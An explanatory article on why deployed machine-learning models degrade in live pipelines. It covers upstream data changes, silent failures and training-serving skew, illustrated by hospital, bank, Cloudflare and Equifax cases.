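# Reliability of deployed machine-learning models in real-time pipelines: input variation and dependence on surrounding systems

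## What a validation result covers, and what changes when a model goes live

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer program fits to past examples to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to judge whether a card payment is fraudulent, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will fall ill. Before release, developers usually measure how well the model does on examples that were not used to fit it. The model's validated performance is the result of this test, obtained on stated data, under stated conditions and with a stated version of the system.

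After release, the model runs inside a pipeline, the chain of systems that collects data, turns it into model inputs, runs the model and acts on its output. Other teams, and often other companies, keep changing parts of that chain, which can make the decisions worse even when the model file stays the same.

### One card payment, from record to decision

Suppose a customer taps a card for £240 in an electronics shop. The shop's terminal creates a record with the amount, currency, time, card number and a code for the type of merchant, and the payment network carries it to the bank. The bank's customer database adds a home address, and an outside supplier adds a risk rating for the shop. All of these are upstream systems, meaning that the model's inputs depend on their output.

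Before the records reach the model, code converts them into features, the individual input values the model receives. One feature might be the number of payments on the card in the past hour, and another the payment amount divided by the card's average payment over ninety days. For a £240 payment on a card that averages £40, the second feature is 6. The model uses a few hundred such numbers to compute a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. Running a trained model on live requests, together with the software and hardware this requires, is called serving.

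The system compares the model's score with a decision threshold and acts if the score is higher. The bank declines this payment if the threshold is 0.80 but allows it if the threshold is 0.85. The system also needs a fallback, which is what it does when an input or the model is missing, late or rejected. If the shop's risk rating never arrives, for example, the system might use an average rating, or skip the model and apply a simple rule.

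A bank may not get the label for a payment, meaning the right answer for that case, until the cardholder disputes it weeks later. This wait is called the label delay. A declined payment may never get a label, because nobody disputes a payment that did not go through. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. In three of the groups, participants described this same problem, in which the system's own interventions hide the outcomes a team needs to check the system.

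### What the result is conditional on

Suppose the bank's validation found that the system catches 80% of frauds and wrongly declines one honest payment in 500. Those figures hold for the payments in the validation data, with their particular mix of shops, countries and types of fraud. They also hold for one version of the model, the software around it and the feature code, which determines details such as whether a refund counts towards the ninety-day average. The figures were measured at a threshold of 0.80, and changing it would change both of them without changing any payment's score.

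The timing of data is the easiest condition to overlook. Validation normally uses stored records, which people and systems have had days or weeks to complete and correct. A live model gets only the data that has arrived by the time it runs. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes this difference at the University of Michigan's hospital. Data typically took between a day and a week to get from the patient record system into the research database that the team had used to develop its model. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result itself, so a model that had this flag in validation may not have it in live use.

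A validation result therefore remains true after a later change in the pipeline, but it describes a system that no longer runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST that deals mostly with generative AI, makes the broader point that evaluations before release take place predominantly in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. Teams also do not always keep track of the conditions a validation result applies to. Of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues ran, only one had practitioners who reported recording the version of the decision settings. The sample is small, but thresholds are easy to change, and an unrecorded change is hard to find afterwards.

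The concern largely goes back to Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They pointed out that the learning code is a tiny part of a working system and that maintenance problems build up in the rest, which is mostly data plumbing. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a model mixes its inputs together and a change in one can alter what the others contribute. They also warned about hand-set thresholds that nobody revisits after a model update. They argued from experience at Google and did not measure how much such problems reduce performance.

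Since then, tools have improved more than practice has. Google built automatic checks of incoming data, which covered more than 700 of its pipelines by 2019, and released the software for others to use. Yet Rao and colleagues still call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who turn prototypes into working systems, reports almost the same complaint as before about data errors that broke nothing but gradually made a model less correct and fed into business decisions.

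### Faults that raise no error

Ordinary software often crashes when it has a fault, but a model will accept almost any number of the right type. This makes silent failures possible, which are faults after which the system keeps producing plausible but worse outputs without raising an error.

*Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* (Colyer, 2019) summarises a case that Google engineers based on a real outage. A request to another system began to fail for some of the data, returning −1 as an error code. Because the feature was also a whole number, the −1 passed into the live inputs and everything looked normal. The model's owners could not see the code that generated the value. They could only have noticed that −1 had become more common in one slice of the data.

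A team that notices such a shift still has to work out what it means. Suppose the average foreign payment at the bank rises in July. Customers may be on holiday and spending more, which would be a population change, a real change in the cases the model receives. Or a supplier's update may have started sending foreign amounts in local currency instead of pounds, so that only the recording has changed. Either way, the amounts in the model's inputs rise, and a drift test, which compares recent inputs with older ones, can raise the same alarm. Leest and colleagues add that neither the source of a shift nor its size shows whether anyone needs to intervene. For example, some internal faults are harmless, while some outside changes are fundamental.

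A population can also change in different ways: the mix of inputs can shift, or the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20%. On New Year's Eve, a larger share of rides are near Times Square, but tips for a given kind of ride stay the same. In a recession, the rides may look the same while riders tip less. The model can cope with the first change if it already handles Times Square rides well, but the second makes the relationship it learned out of date.

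### Three sources of lost performance

It is possible to put all this into one sum. Let f be the validated model, including its decision threshold, and let f′ be the model as the system actually serves it. Let x be the record of a case as validation would have had it, and T(x) what the model receives live for the same case. P is the validation population and P′ the live one. Loss is any measure of error that gets larger as decisions get worse, such as the share of wrong decisions. Write L(f, x, P) for the average loss of f on inputs x over population P. Live loss minus validated loss, or L(f′, T(x), P′) − L(f, x, P), then equals the sum of three brackets:

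- **Serving:** [L(f′, T(x), P′) − L(f, T(x), P′)]
- **Input:** [L(f, T(x), P′) − L(f, x, P′)]
- **Population:** [L(f, x, P′) − L(f, x, P)]

The serving bracket compares two versions of the model on the same live inputs. It includes the effects of a software update that shifts the scores or a mistyped threshold. The input bracket keeps the model fixed and compares the same real cases as the live system recorded them and as validation would have recorded them. It includes the −1 values and training-serving skew, a difference between how a feature is computed for training and how it is computed live. The population bracket keeps the model and recording method fixed and changes only the cases.

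The brackets add up exactly, because each middle quantity appears once with a plus and once with a minus, but their sizes depend on the order of subtraction. Suppose a fault in the merchant code affects only online payments. With correct records, the bank misjudges 1% of payments in shops and 3% of payments online. The fault raises the online figure to 13%. Online payments made up 10% of the validation data and now make up 50% of live traffic, while serving has not changed. The error is then 1.2% in validation and 7.0% live, a loss of 5.8 percentage points.

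| Order of subtraction | Input bracket | Population bracket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault measured on the live population, as in the sum above | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Fault measured on the validation population | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Both rows are correct. The fault does more damage because online payments have grown, so the extra damage can't be attributed to the fault or the growth alone. But the bank is likely to want to know how much of the error would go away if it repaired the feed today, and the first row gives that figure, 5.0 points.

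Another option is to average over all possible orders using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here, this attributes 3.0 points to the input and 2.8 to the population. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in performance among several shifts in the data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) replaces one part of the data distribution at a time, then uses Shapley values to divide each part's effect among individual variables. Averaging makes the shares independent of the order, but the input's share of 3.0 points is no longer the answer to the bank's question about today's repair.

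Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do a similar calculation for a model that moves from one population to another. In their example, a model that predicts employment is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and for 61% in Maryland. They separate the effect of a different mix of people from the effect of a changed relation between a person's features and the outcome, though they admit that part of the allocation "can be somewhat arbitrary". They list changes in measurement error among the causes of a changed relation, so someone who has only live inputs and outcomes can mistake a recording fault for a change in the world. Telling the two apart requires both versions of the same case, x and T(x), and eventually the label.

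The sum leaves out losses from late outputs, because each bracket compares an output with an outcome and none accounts for when the output arrives. If the fraud score is correct but arrives after the bank has had to answer the shop, all three brackets can be zero and the fraud still goes through.

### A hospital that measured two of the three

Ötles and colleagues did this kind of subtraction on a real system. Their model estimates each day how likely a hospital patient is to develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a serious infection of the gut. They validated it on stored records of 25,341 hospital stays from July 2019 to June 2020. They then ran it live for almost a year on 26,864 stays without showing clinicians the scores. In such a shadow run, the system works on live inputs but its outputs have no effect. Afterwards they extracted the records of those live stays again by the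 route used for validation, which gave them both x and T(x) for the live population. They used the same model and preprocessing throughout, so the comparison has no serving bracket.

They used two measures. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the infection higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

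| | 2019–20, validation records | 2020–21, same route as validation | 2020–21, live inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The change to a new year of patients, the year of COVID-19, raised AUROC by 0.005, while the live inputs lowered it by 0.016. The change of year worsened the Brier score by 0.023, and the live inputs worsened it by about 0.003. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its risk estimates had moved away from the actual frequencies, mostly because of the change of year.

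Ötles and colleagues conclude that the gap was primarily due to the data infrastructure. This holds only for AUROC, and the evidence is weak. Only 188 of the live stays ended in an infection, the 95% interval for the total AUROC gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and the part due to the live inputs was not statistically significant. The study also covers only one model in one hospital, so it is better evidence that the effects of pipelines and populations can be measured separately than that pipelines usually matter more.

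Small average differences also hid some large ones. Of the model's 8,070 features, 6,178 differed at least once between the two versions of the same patient-day, and 1,612 differed more than 1% of the time. Most of these differences barely changed the risk scores. But for 46 stays, which a hospital looking only at the AUROC would have missed, the two versions gave risk scores at least 0.5 apart. In 41 of those stays, the live pipeline had failed to run on many of the days.

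### Why the repair depends on the source

The usual remedy for a model that has got worse is to retrain it on recent data, which can be right after a population change. If only the mix of examples has changed, Cai and colleagues suggest giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new population, but if the relation between features and outcomes has changed, they suggest collecting new labels or features.

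Retraining after a pipeline fault can make things worse. In the Google example, the model trained every day on the previous day's live data, so the −1 values soon became training data. The next model learned from these error codes as if they were real data, and it did worse on the affected slice. Repairing the feed at that point disrupts the model again, because it has not learned to expect the correct values. It is better to repair the feed first, then remove or correct the bad records, and only then consider whether the model needs retraining.

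Sculley and colleagues describe a case in which correcting an input makes a model worse. The input had long been miscalibrated, and the model had learned to fit the error. When the input's owners correct it without announcing the change, the model's performance drops even though the data are better. The sensible long-term response is to retrain on the corrected input, but the people who run the model need to know about the correction to do this.

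## How changes in upstream data systems reach the model

People who run databases, sensors and data services change them for good reasons, such as tidying a table, replacing a supplier or tightening security, often without knowing that a model depends on the result. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for self-repairing pipelines and sorts pipeline failures into six classes. One class covers changes to a table's schema (its columns and their types), which owners frequently make without notice. Another covers changes at the source, including a new way of filling in a field. The paper doesn't measure how common each class is.

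The same upstream change can cause a visible error or a silent failure, depending mostly on the code that receives the data.

### What each kind of change does to a feature

If the database team at the bank from the previous section renames the column "merchant_code" to "merchant_category", feature code that looks up the old name will usually stop with an error. But programmers often write code that returns an empty value when a field is absent, so that one odd record can't stop the whole pipeline. In that case, the rename removes the merchant code from every payment without raising an error. Dropping the column has the same effects.

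A change in a field's data type usually causes an error when code does arithmetic on that field. If the amount arrives as the text "240" instead of the number 240, most languages raise an error when the code tries to divide it by the card's average. Type changes in identifiers are more dangerous because code doesn't do arithmetic on identifiers, so this error never occurs. If someone converts a column of merchant codes from text to numbers, 0742 becomes 742, and a lookup for 0742 finds nothing.

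*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incident reports from systems that chain several AI components. In one, a threshold of 0.85 reportedly became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programming languages, failed a check for exact equality, and caused the system to drop 23% of its results without an error. This is a little puzzling because the standard 64-bit format stores both as the same number, but the check may have compared them as text.

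A change in units almost never triggers an error. If the payment network starts sending amounts in pence instead of pounds, a £240 payment arrives as 24,000, and the feature that divides it by the card's ninety-day average of £40 jumps from 6 to 600. The feature then drifts back as payments in pence enter the average. If the customer makes one payment a day, a £240 payment gives about 12 after 45 days and exactly 6 after 90 days, so an engineer who checks the ratio at that point will see nothing wrong, even though nobody has fixed the fault. Any feature that uses the raw amount stays a hundred times too high.

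Changes to codes also tend not to raise errors. If the network splits the code for electronics shops in two, the model has no past examples of either new code. The software that prepares the model's inputs commonly puts unknown codes into a category called "other", so electronics shops end up there. Software that rejects unknown codes would raise an error instead, but it would also reject every legitimate new code.

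Duplicated rows distort some features and leave others unchanged. If every payment record arrives twice, a count of three payments in the past hour becomes six, but a ninety-day average payment of £40 stays the same, because each payment counts twice in both the total and the number of payments. The model then receives a combination of features that may never have occurred in its training data. The pipeline raises no error unless the extra rows exceed a size limit.

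A join matches rows from two tables by a shared key, such as a shop number. If the risk supplier starts writing "GB-5521" instead of "5521", no rows match. Depending on the type of join, the pipeline then either drops the payment or keeps it with an empty risk rating, without raising an error. A practitioner in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues described a pipeline with a join and some filters, whose team took a few months to notice that one filter had excluded a quarter of the data.

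Several of these faults produce a missing value, which pipelines are usually designed to replace with a default without raising an error. If the default is zero rather than an average, the shop could be marked as the safest in the country. Defaults are reasonable when a few values are missing at random, but when an upstream change removes a field for everyone, they replace what could have been an obvious error with a constant that looks like data.

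The hardest change to catch is one that alters a field's meaning but not its format. The supplier might revise its rating so that a 5 now covers shops that used to get a 7. The column, type and range stay the same, so a schema check passes. Paul and Nandy describe a similar failure in a search system that converted documents and questions into lists of numbers and looked for documents whose numbers were close to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the documents' numbers with a newer conversion model, while questions still went through the old one. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned its usual number of documents. A language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

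### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A single change can cause an obvious failure in one version of a piece of software and, at the same time, an unnoticed failure in another. The network company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of such a case on the day it happened. Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, and its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request for signs that it came from a program rather than a person. Customers can write rules that block requests based on this score.

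The model depends on a file that lists the features it uses. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots. The query retrieved the names and types of all columns in a table. It specified the table but not the database, which made no difference for a long time because the account running it could see only one database.

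At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that accounts could also see a second database, which held the underlying pieces of the same tables. The query now returned the columns from both databases, so the feature file filled with duplicate rows even though no data had changed.

The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, and it normally used about 60. Cloudflare writes that the number of rows more than doubled and that the bad file had more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, which would have fitted, and Cloudflare gives no count that shows how the file exceeded 200.

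Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one. Both versions received the bad file:

- **The newer proxy** hit the limit, had no code to handle the resulting error, and crashed. Visitors to the affected websites saw an error page.
- **The older proxy** raised no error. It failed to compute the scores properly and gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

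Cloudflare's bot scores normally run from 1 to 99, and a low score means a request is probably automated. A zero means the system computed no score, but a rule that blocks every request below a certain score also blocks zeros. Customers with rules against bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people, while customers who didn't use the score in their rules noticed nothing. Cloudflare's account of the outage plots server errors, which would show the requests that failed with an error but not those wrongly given a zero.

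The more visible failure was not necessarily less harmful. The newer proxy took whole websites offline, and at 13:05 Cloudflare reduced the damage by moving two internal services back to an earlier version of the proxy, where the same fault had a smaller effect. But the visible failure was detected quickly. The first errors appeared at 11:28 according to the timeline (11:20 according to the text), and an automated test caught them at 11:31. If a score of zero for every request had been the only symptom, it could have gone on for much longer.

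Engineers spent more than two of the roughly three hours before the main recovery finding the cause. They usually look for a change that coincides with the start of a failure, but this failure stopped and restarted repeatedly. Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually across a group of database machines, so a rebuild produced a bad file only if the query ran on a machine that already had the change. If half of the machines had it, each rebuild would have an even chance of producing a bad file, and over the twelve rebuilds in an hour the network would switch from working to failing or back an average of five to six times.

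Cloudflare's team suspected a large attack because the failure came and went, whereas a wrong setting normally causes a steady failure. Then the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting it as well. The failure became steady only once every database machine produced the bad file.

The first symptom also misled the team. It looked like a slowdown in Workers KV, a storage service that relies on the proxy, so they spent time limiting traffic and accounts there. Eshun and colleagues say that a symptom usually appears several steps downstream of its cause, so they want pipelines to record where each piece of data came from. Leest and colleagues found that such records often exist but are kept separate from the monitoring signals that would prompt an engineer to check them.

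By 13:37 Cloudflare's team was confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 the team stopped creating new files, and by 14:30 a known good version had restored most core traffic. The remaining services were back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare's planned fixes include checking files from its own systems as strictly as files from users.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

A fault that is entirely silent can last far longer. The US credit bureau Equifax sells credit scores to lenders, so it is an upstream system for any bank that uses those scores in its decisions. Equifax (2022) acknowledged that a coding issue on an old server had affected how it calculated some scores between 17 March and 6 April 2022. The issue did not change the information in consumers' credit reports.

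A step between the reports and the scores had changed. *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed*, in National Mortgage Professional, cites an anonymous source in the credit resale business who said that some calculated values may have been incorrect, such as the number of credit inquiries within one month or the age of a person's oldest account. These values are features in the sense used here. A wrong number of inquiries is still a small whole number, and a score calculated from it still looks like a credit score.

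A letter from Senator Warren's office cites a large bank that reported incorrect credit scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average error of 8 points. A range check would not catch errors that small, because scores typically run from 300 to 850. The Washington Times (2022) quotes Equifax as saying that scores moved by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 consumers, and reports that some applicants got the wrong interest rate or were rejected.

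According to *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* (National Mortgage News), the fault came from a code change on Equifax's Online Model Server, and the company later paid $725,000 to settle a complaint by New York's attorney general.

### Hospitals that change how they record patients

Cloudflare and Equifax described what went wrong but did not measure how much worse the models performed. Medical researchers have come closer to measuring this, because hospitals keep years of records that span known system changes. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The public version of these records hides the true dates, so earlier researchers had mixed all years together when they tested models. Nestor and colleagues got permission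 to use the year of each stay.

In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new system used different numbers to identify each kind of measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. For a model trained on item 211, that column would be empty for every patient in the new system. The researchers' code filled the gaps as it would for any measurement that a nurse had not taken, and the models kept making predictions.

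The team trained models to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of a stay, and retrained them for each test year on all earlier years. It prepared one set of inputs with the raw item numbers and a second after clinical experts had grouped 181 items into 68 medical concepts. In the second set, both heart-rate items fed the same feature. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC, the ranking measure from the Michigan comparison, between the first test year and any later one.

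| Model | Largest fall with raw item numbers | Largest fall with grouped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both columns cover the same patients and years, so the difference between them comes from how the team represented the records. With raw item numbers, the steepest losses came at the 2008 change. The random forest's AUROC fell by 0.29, more than half the distance between random guessing (0.5) and perfect prediction (1). Yearly retraining didn't solve the problem. Most models were slow to recover, and only GRU-D began to do so, after about two years of new data. Tests that mixed the years would have hidden much of this, since they gave the random forest an AUROC of 0.82 with raw inputs, against an average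 of 0.76 when it was tested on future years.

Nobody was using these models on patients, and the experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a live system. A hospital that replaces its record system has to reconnect any model that reads from it, and somebody would probably notice if every measurement vanished on the same day. Smaller changes are easier to miss. For example, in the same data, one item for mean arterial blood pressure suddenly became more frequent in 2004, with no change of record system to prompt anyone to look.

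Grouping by experts works because it gives the model the heart rate instead of an identifier specific to one product. However, experts must do the grouping by hand, and it is specific to one hospital's database. Nestor and colleagues also tried to automate it by matching the items' text descriptions. This helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat but did not restore the performance of the random forest or the LSTM.

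Changes in diagnostic codes have a similar effect. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in October 2015. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports on a neural network trained on patients up to the end of 2013 and tested month by month on later ones. The network's AUROC for heart failure and stroke declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. A change in the patient population could well explain the gradual decline, but the new codes explain the sudden drop much more easily.

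Translating the old codes into the new ones may not be enough to fix the problem. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* maps both editions to a common set of codes for another hospital dataset, and the code frequencies from different periods still form separate groups. Some of this separation may reflect a real change in the patients.

A new coding scheme can also change the labels. If researchers identify patients with sepsis by discharge codes, a new coding policy changes who counts as having had sepsis, so the model's measured performance changes even if its inputs stay the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* gives this as a possible reason why predicted risks drifted away from recorded outcomes for delirium and sepsis. The study labelled both from discharge codes, whereas it labelled kidney injury from laboratory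 values, which coding changes are less likely to affect. It did not test this explanation.

### How often the pipeline is at fault

The best-known count of such failures, Papasian and Underwood's *How ML Breaks* (2020), is now fairly old. The two Google engineers reviewed the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it had to do with machine learning and by whether it came from the system being distributed, meaning that its work is spread over many machines that have to coordinate. A majority of the outages were not centred on machine learning.

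The outage figures here come from secondhand summaries. Huyen's Stanford course notes, *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), report 96 outages over 15 years, of which 60 (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as incorrectly joined data. In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon, a Google colleague of the people who did the original analysis, classifies 30% of the outages as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. Huyen's numbers would leave 37.5% for machine learning, so the two summaries probably define machine-learning causes differently.

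The study supports the view that a team needs ordinary software engineering to keep a model working. It is weaker evidence of how often upstream data make a model worse, because it covers only outages, which are problems that people noticed and wrote up. Underwood (2021) later extended the point from outages to quality in *SRE for ML*, arguing that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, lack of resources or serving settings rather than from the modelling. Huyen adds that much of what looks like a changing world on a monitoring screen is an internal error. The head of technology at a monitoring company told her that the share was 80%, but this is a single estimate from a vendor with a commercial interest in monitoring.

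Newer studies mostly cover systems built around large language models, and their results depend heavily on which incidents they count. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service for running such models. About 74% showed up as the same generic server error, and automatic monitoring caught about 74% before a customer complained. Their classification has no category for wrong data from upstream, so a fault like Equifax's would have been unlikely to appear in it.

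Paul and Nandy included such faults and got very different results. In 51% of their 150 incidents, the system passed all its health checks while its outputs were wrong. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes for crashes. Four of their categories, which together make up 26% of the incidents, resemble the changes described above: outdated search indexes, changed schemas, type conversion errors and mismatched text encodings.

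Those percentages are only indicative, because 97 of the reports come from public sources on open-source projects and the other 53 come from a small number of organisations. But *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports nearly the same share in public records of AI incidents, with 19 of 36 verifiable cases classed as silent. Its cases are skewed towards incidents with documented harm. Neither collection can include silent failures that nobody found, so the true share is probably higher than half.

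### Twenty feeds at 99.9%

A model that depends on many feeds can receive wrong data much more often than any one feed is wrong. Suppose the bank's features come from 20 feeds, each correct 99.9% of the time, with independent faults. The probability that all 20 are correct at once is 0.999^20, or about 0.980. At least one is therefore wrong about 2% of the time, or some 174 hours a year, although each feed is wrong for less than nine. For the total to fall to nine hours, each feed could be wrong for only about 26 minutes a year. With ten feeds at the original 99.9%, the total would be about 87 hours. McGlohon recommends simpler models with fewer dependencies for this sort of reason.

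Faults in different feeds are probably not independent, because feeds share databases, networks, suppliers and staff. McGlohon notes that machine-learning pipelines may share feature data and sometimes depend on each other. At Cloudflare, one bad file disrupted website traffic, storage, logins and the company's dashboard because they all relied on the same proxy. Shared causes make faults coincide, and their effect on the total may be unexpected.

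| How the faults of the 20 feeds fall | Hours a year with at least one feed wrong | Hours a year with two or more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 175 | 0 |
| They are independent | 174 | 1.6 |
| They always occur together | 8.8 | 8.8, with all 20 wrong |

The figure of 174 hours is therefore almost the worst case for the number of hours in which something is wrong. When failures share a cause, fewer hours are affected, but more features are wrong in each of them. A model can often tolerate one wrong feature if the others carry similar information, as most of the small differences at Michigan barely changed the risk scores. The bank's model has much less correct information to use when the customer database, the payment history and the shop's rating all fail at the same time.

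The 99.9% figure is also somewhat doubtful, because suppliers can measure whether data arrived much more easily than whether the data were right. A feed that is correct 99.9% of the time is wrong for about 8.8 hours a year. A single silent fault of 4.2 days, the average in Paul and Nandy's collection, equals more than eleven years of errors at that rate. Equifax's fault lasted about 20 days. It did not affect every score, but if the feed is counted as wrong for the whole period, the fault equals nearly 55 years of errors.

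## Features computed differently in training and in live use

Many pipelines compute each feature twice, once to build the table of past cases for training and validation, and once for live requests. If the two computations give different values for the same case, the pipeline has training-serving skew, and the model can receive a wrong value even when every upstream system sends correct data.

### Why there are two computations

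Training requires the features of perhaps millions of past cases at once. An analyst gets them by querying complete historical tables, and it doesn't matter much if the query takes hours. In live use, the bank has only a fraction of a second to respond to each payment, too little time to search ninety days of records. A separate program therefore updates the counts and averages as payments arrive and keeps them in a cache, a fast store of ready-made values.

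Different people often write the training and live versions of a feature. In an account of practice at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, Almeida says that data scientists usually train a model and machine-learning engineers put it into live use. He blames miscommunication between them for most of the skew present when a model is first released, and upstream changes for most of the skew that appears later.

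At the Michigan hospital, Ötles and colleagues had to build a second route for the data because the research database was too slow for live use. The new route delivered medications, vital signs and patients' locations within eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift, because staff can take that long to record non-urgent information. Validation selected patients by an administrative code, while the live system used the hospital's census table.

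### How the two values come to differ

A simplified version of the bank's fraud model shows how much small details can matter. Let n be the number of payments attempted on a card in the 24 hours before the payment being scored. The model's score is

1 / (1 + exp(−(−4 + 0.9n)))

This gives 0.02 for n = 0, 0.40 for n = 4, 0.62 for n = 5 and 0.80 for n = 6. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the bank declines a payment when n is 5 or more.

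Almeida gives the example of a feature named "num_transfers_last_day". The data scientist meant the last 24 hours, but the engineer counted from midnight. If the fraud model had this fault and a thief made three payments just before midnight and three just after, the training code would give n = 6 and the live code n = 3, and the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.21. In another of his examples, the live code counts purchases over 15 days instead of 30. The two programs may also handle missing values differently, with one representing an empty history as "missing" and the other as zero.

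Two programs can also compute a feature differently even when their programmers understood it the same way. Python 3 rounds 2.5 to 2, while Java's usual rounding function gives 3. Python 2 also gave 3, so upgrading Python in only one program can create skew without any change to the feature code. Similarly, if only one program converts merchant names to lower case, a lookup may succeed in training and fail in live use. Google's data-validation system caught a letter-case bug of this kind.

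Almeida recommends ignoring differences of a few decimal places because they usually don't affect the output. This is reasonable for most models, but Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, found an exception in a money-laundering detector tested on simulated payments. He converted the model to another file format, which made it add numbers at lower precision. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the decision threshold was only about 0.0004, and the changes produced 12% more alerts. This rounding happened inside the model, but a rounded feature could push a score across a threshold in the same way.

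The two values also differ when stored data changes after the live prediction. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's temperature at 9:00 but enters it at 14:00 with the original time. The historical table will show a 9:00 temperature that a model running at noon did not have. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a list of advice for engineers, gives the example of a table of comment or click counts for each document. If training reads the table a week after the live request, it may get a different number.

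### A cache that is half an hour behind

Suppose both programs define n correctly, but the live cache is 30 minutes behind. A thief makes six payments within 20 minutes and then tries a seventh. In validation, the complete table gives n = 6, so the model scores the seventh payment 0.80 and catches it. In live use, the cache contains none of the six, so n = 0, the model scores the payment 0.02, and the bank approves it.

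Range checks don't catch the fault, because zero is a normal value for a card that hasn't been used in the past 24 hours. A check on the feature's average would probably miss it too. The cached count covers a 24-hour window that ends half an hour too early, so it is right on average for cards with steady use. The errors are concentrated in cards with a sudden burst of payments, which are the cards the feature is supposed to detect.

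Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, gives a simple upper limit for how old a live feature can be:

age ≤ L + W + d

L is the time an event takes to reach the feature code, W is the time between recomputations, and d is any delay in reading the result. If payments take 5 minutes to arrive and the bank recomputes the count n every 25 minutes, n is between 5 and 30 minutes old, ignoring d. The bank may catch one burst and miss an identical one, depending on when the last recomputation ran.

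This makes staleness easy to underestimate in a test. Rajula's simulation made a request and recomputed one feature every second, so each request read a fresh value and the feature never exceeded its permitted age. When he built the same pipeline from real databases and messaging software, the feature was too old in 60% of requests. The simulation also gave 60% when he randomised its timing. He used artificial events and a fixed decision rule, so the percentage doesn't measure how common the problem is, but any test that runs in step with the recomputation could underestimate staleness in the same way.

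An early version of his pipeline also had the opposite fault. It recomputed a feature only when a new event arrived, so the value did not change while an account was inactive. At the bank, n could stay at 6 for a card long after a burst, and the model would give the owner's next legitimate payment a score of 0.80.

### Validation that uses the future

Point-in-time correctness means that each training and validation row uses only information that was available to the live system when it made the decision. If validation rows include information that was not yet available, the validation result is too high even if the live pipeline works perfectly.

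Suppose a thief attempts seven payments in 25 minutes on a card with no other payments that day. An analyst computes the feature n by counting all the other payments on the card that day, including those made after the payment being scored. The table shows how many of the seven payments the model flags with different ways of counting.

| How n is counted | Values of n for the seven payments | Payments caught |
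|---|---|---|
| All other payments that day | 6 for every payment | 7 of 7 |
| Earlier payments only, with no delay | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Earlier payments only, with a cache 30 minutes behind | 0 for every payment | 0 of 7 |

In the validation report, the model would catch 100% of these payments, but in live use it catches none. A perfect cache would raise the live figure only to 29%. The other 71 percentage points can't be achieved in live use, because they depend on counting payments that haven't happened yet. In the sum from the first section, the whole gap would appear in the input bracket, which starts from the validation record. The bank might then spend months on a faster cache that couldn't recover most of the apparent loss.

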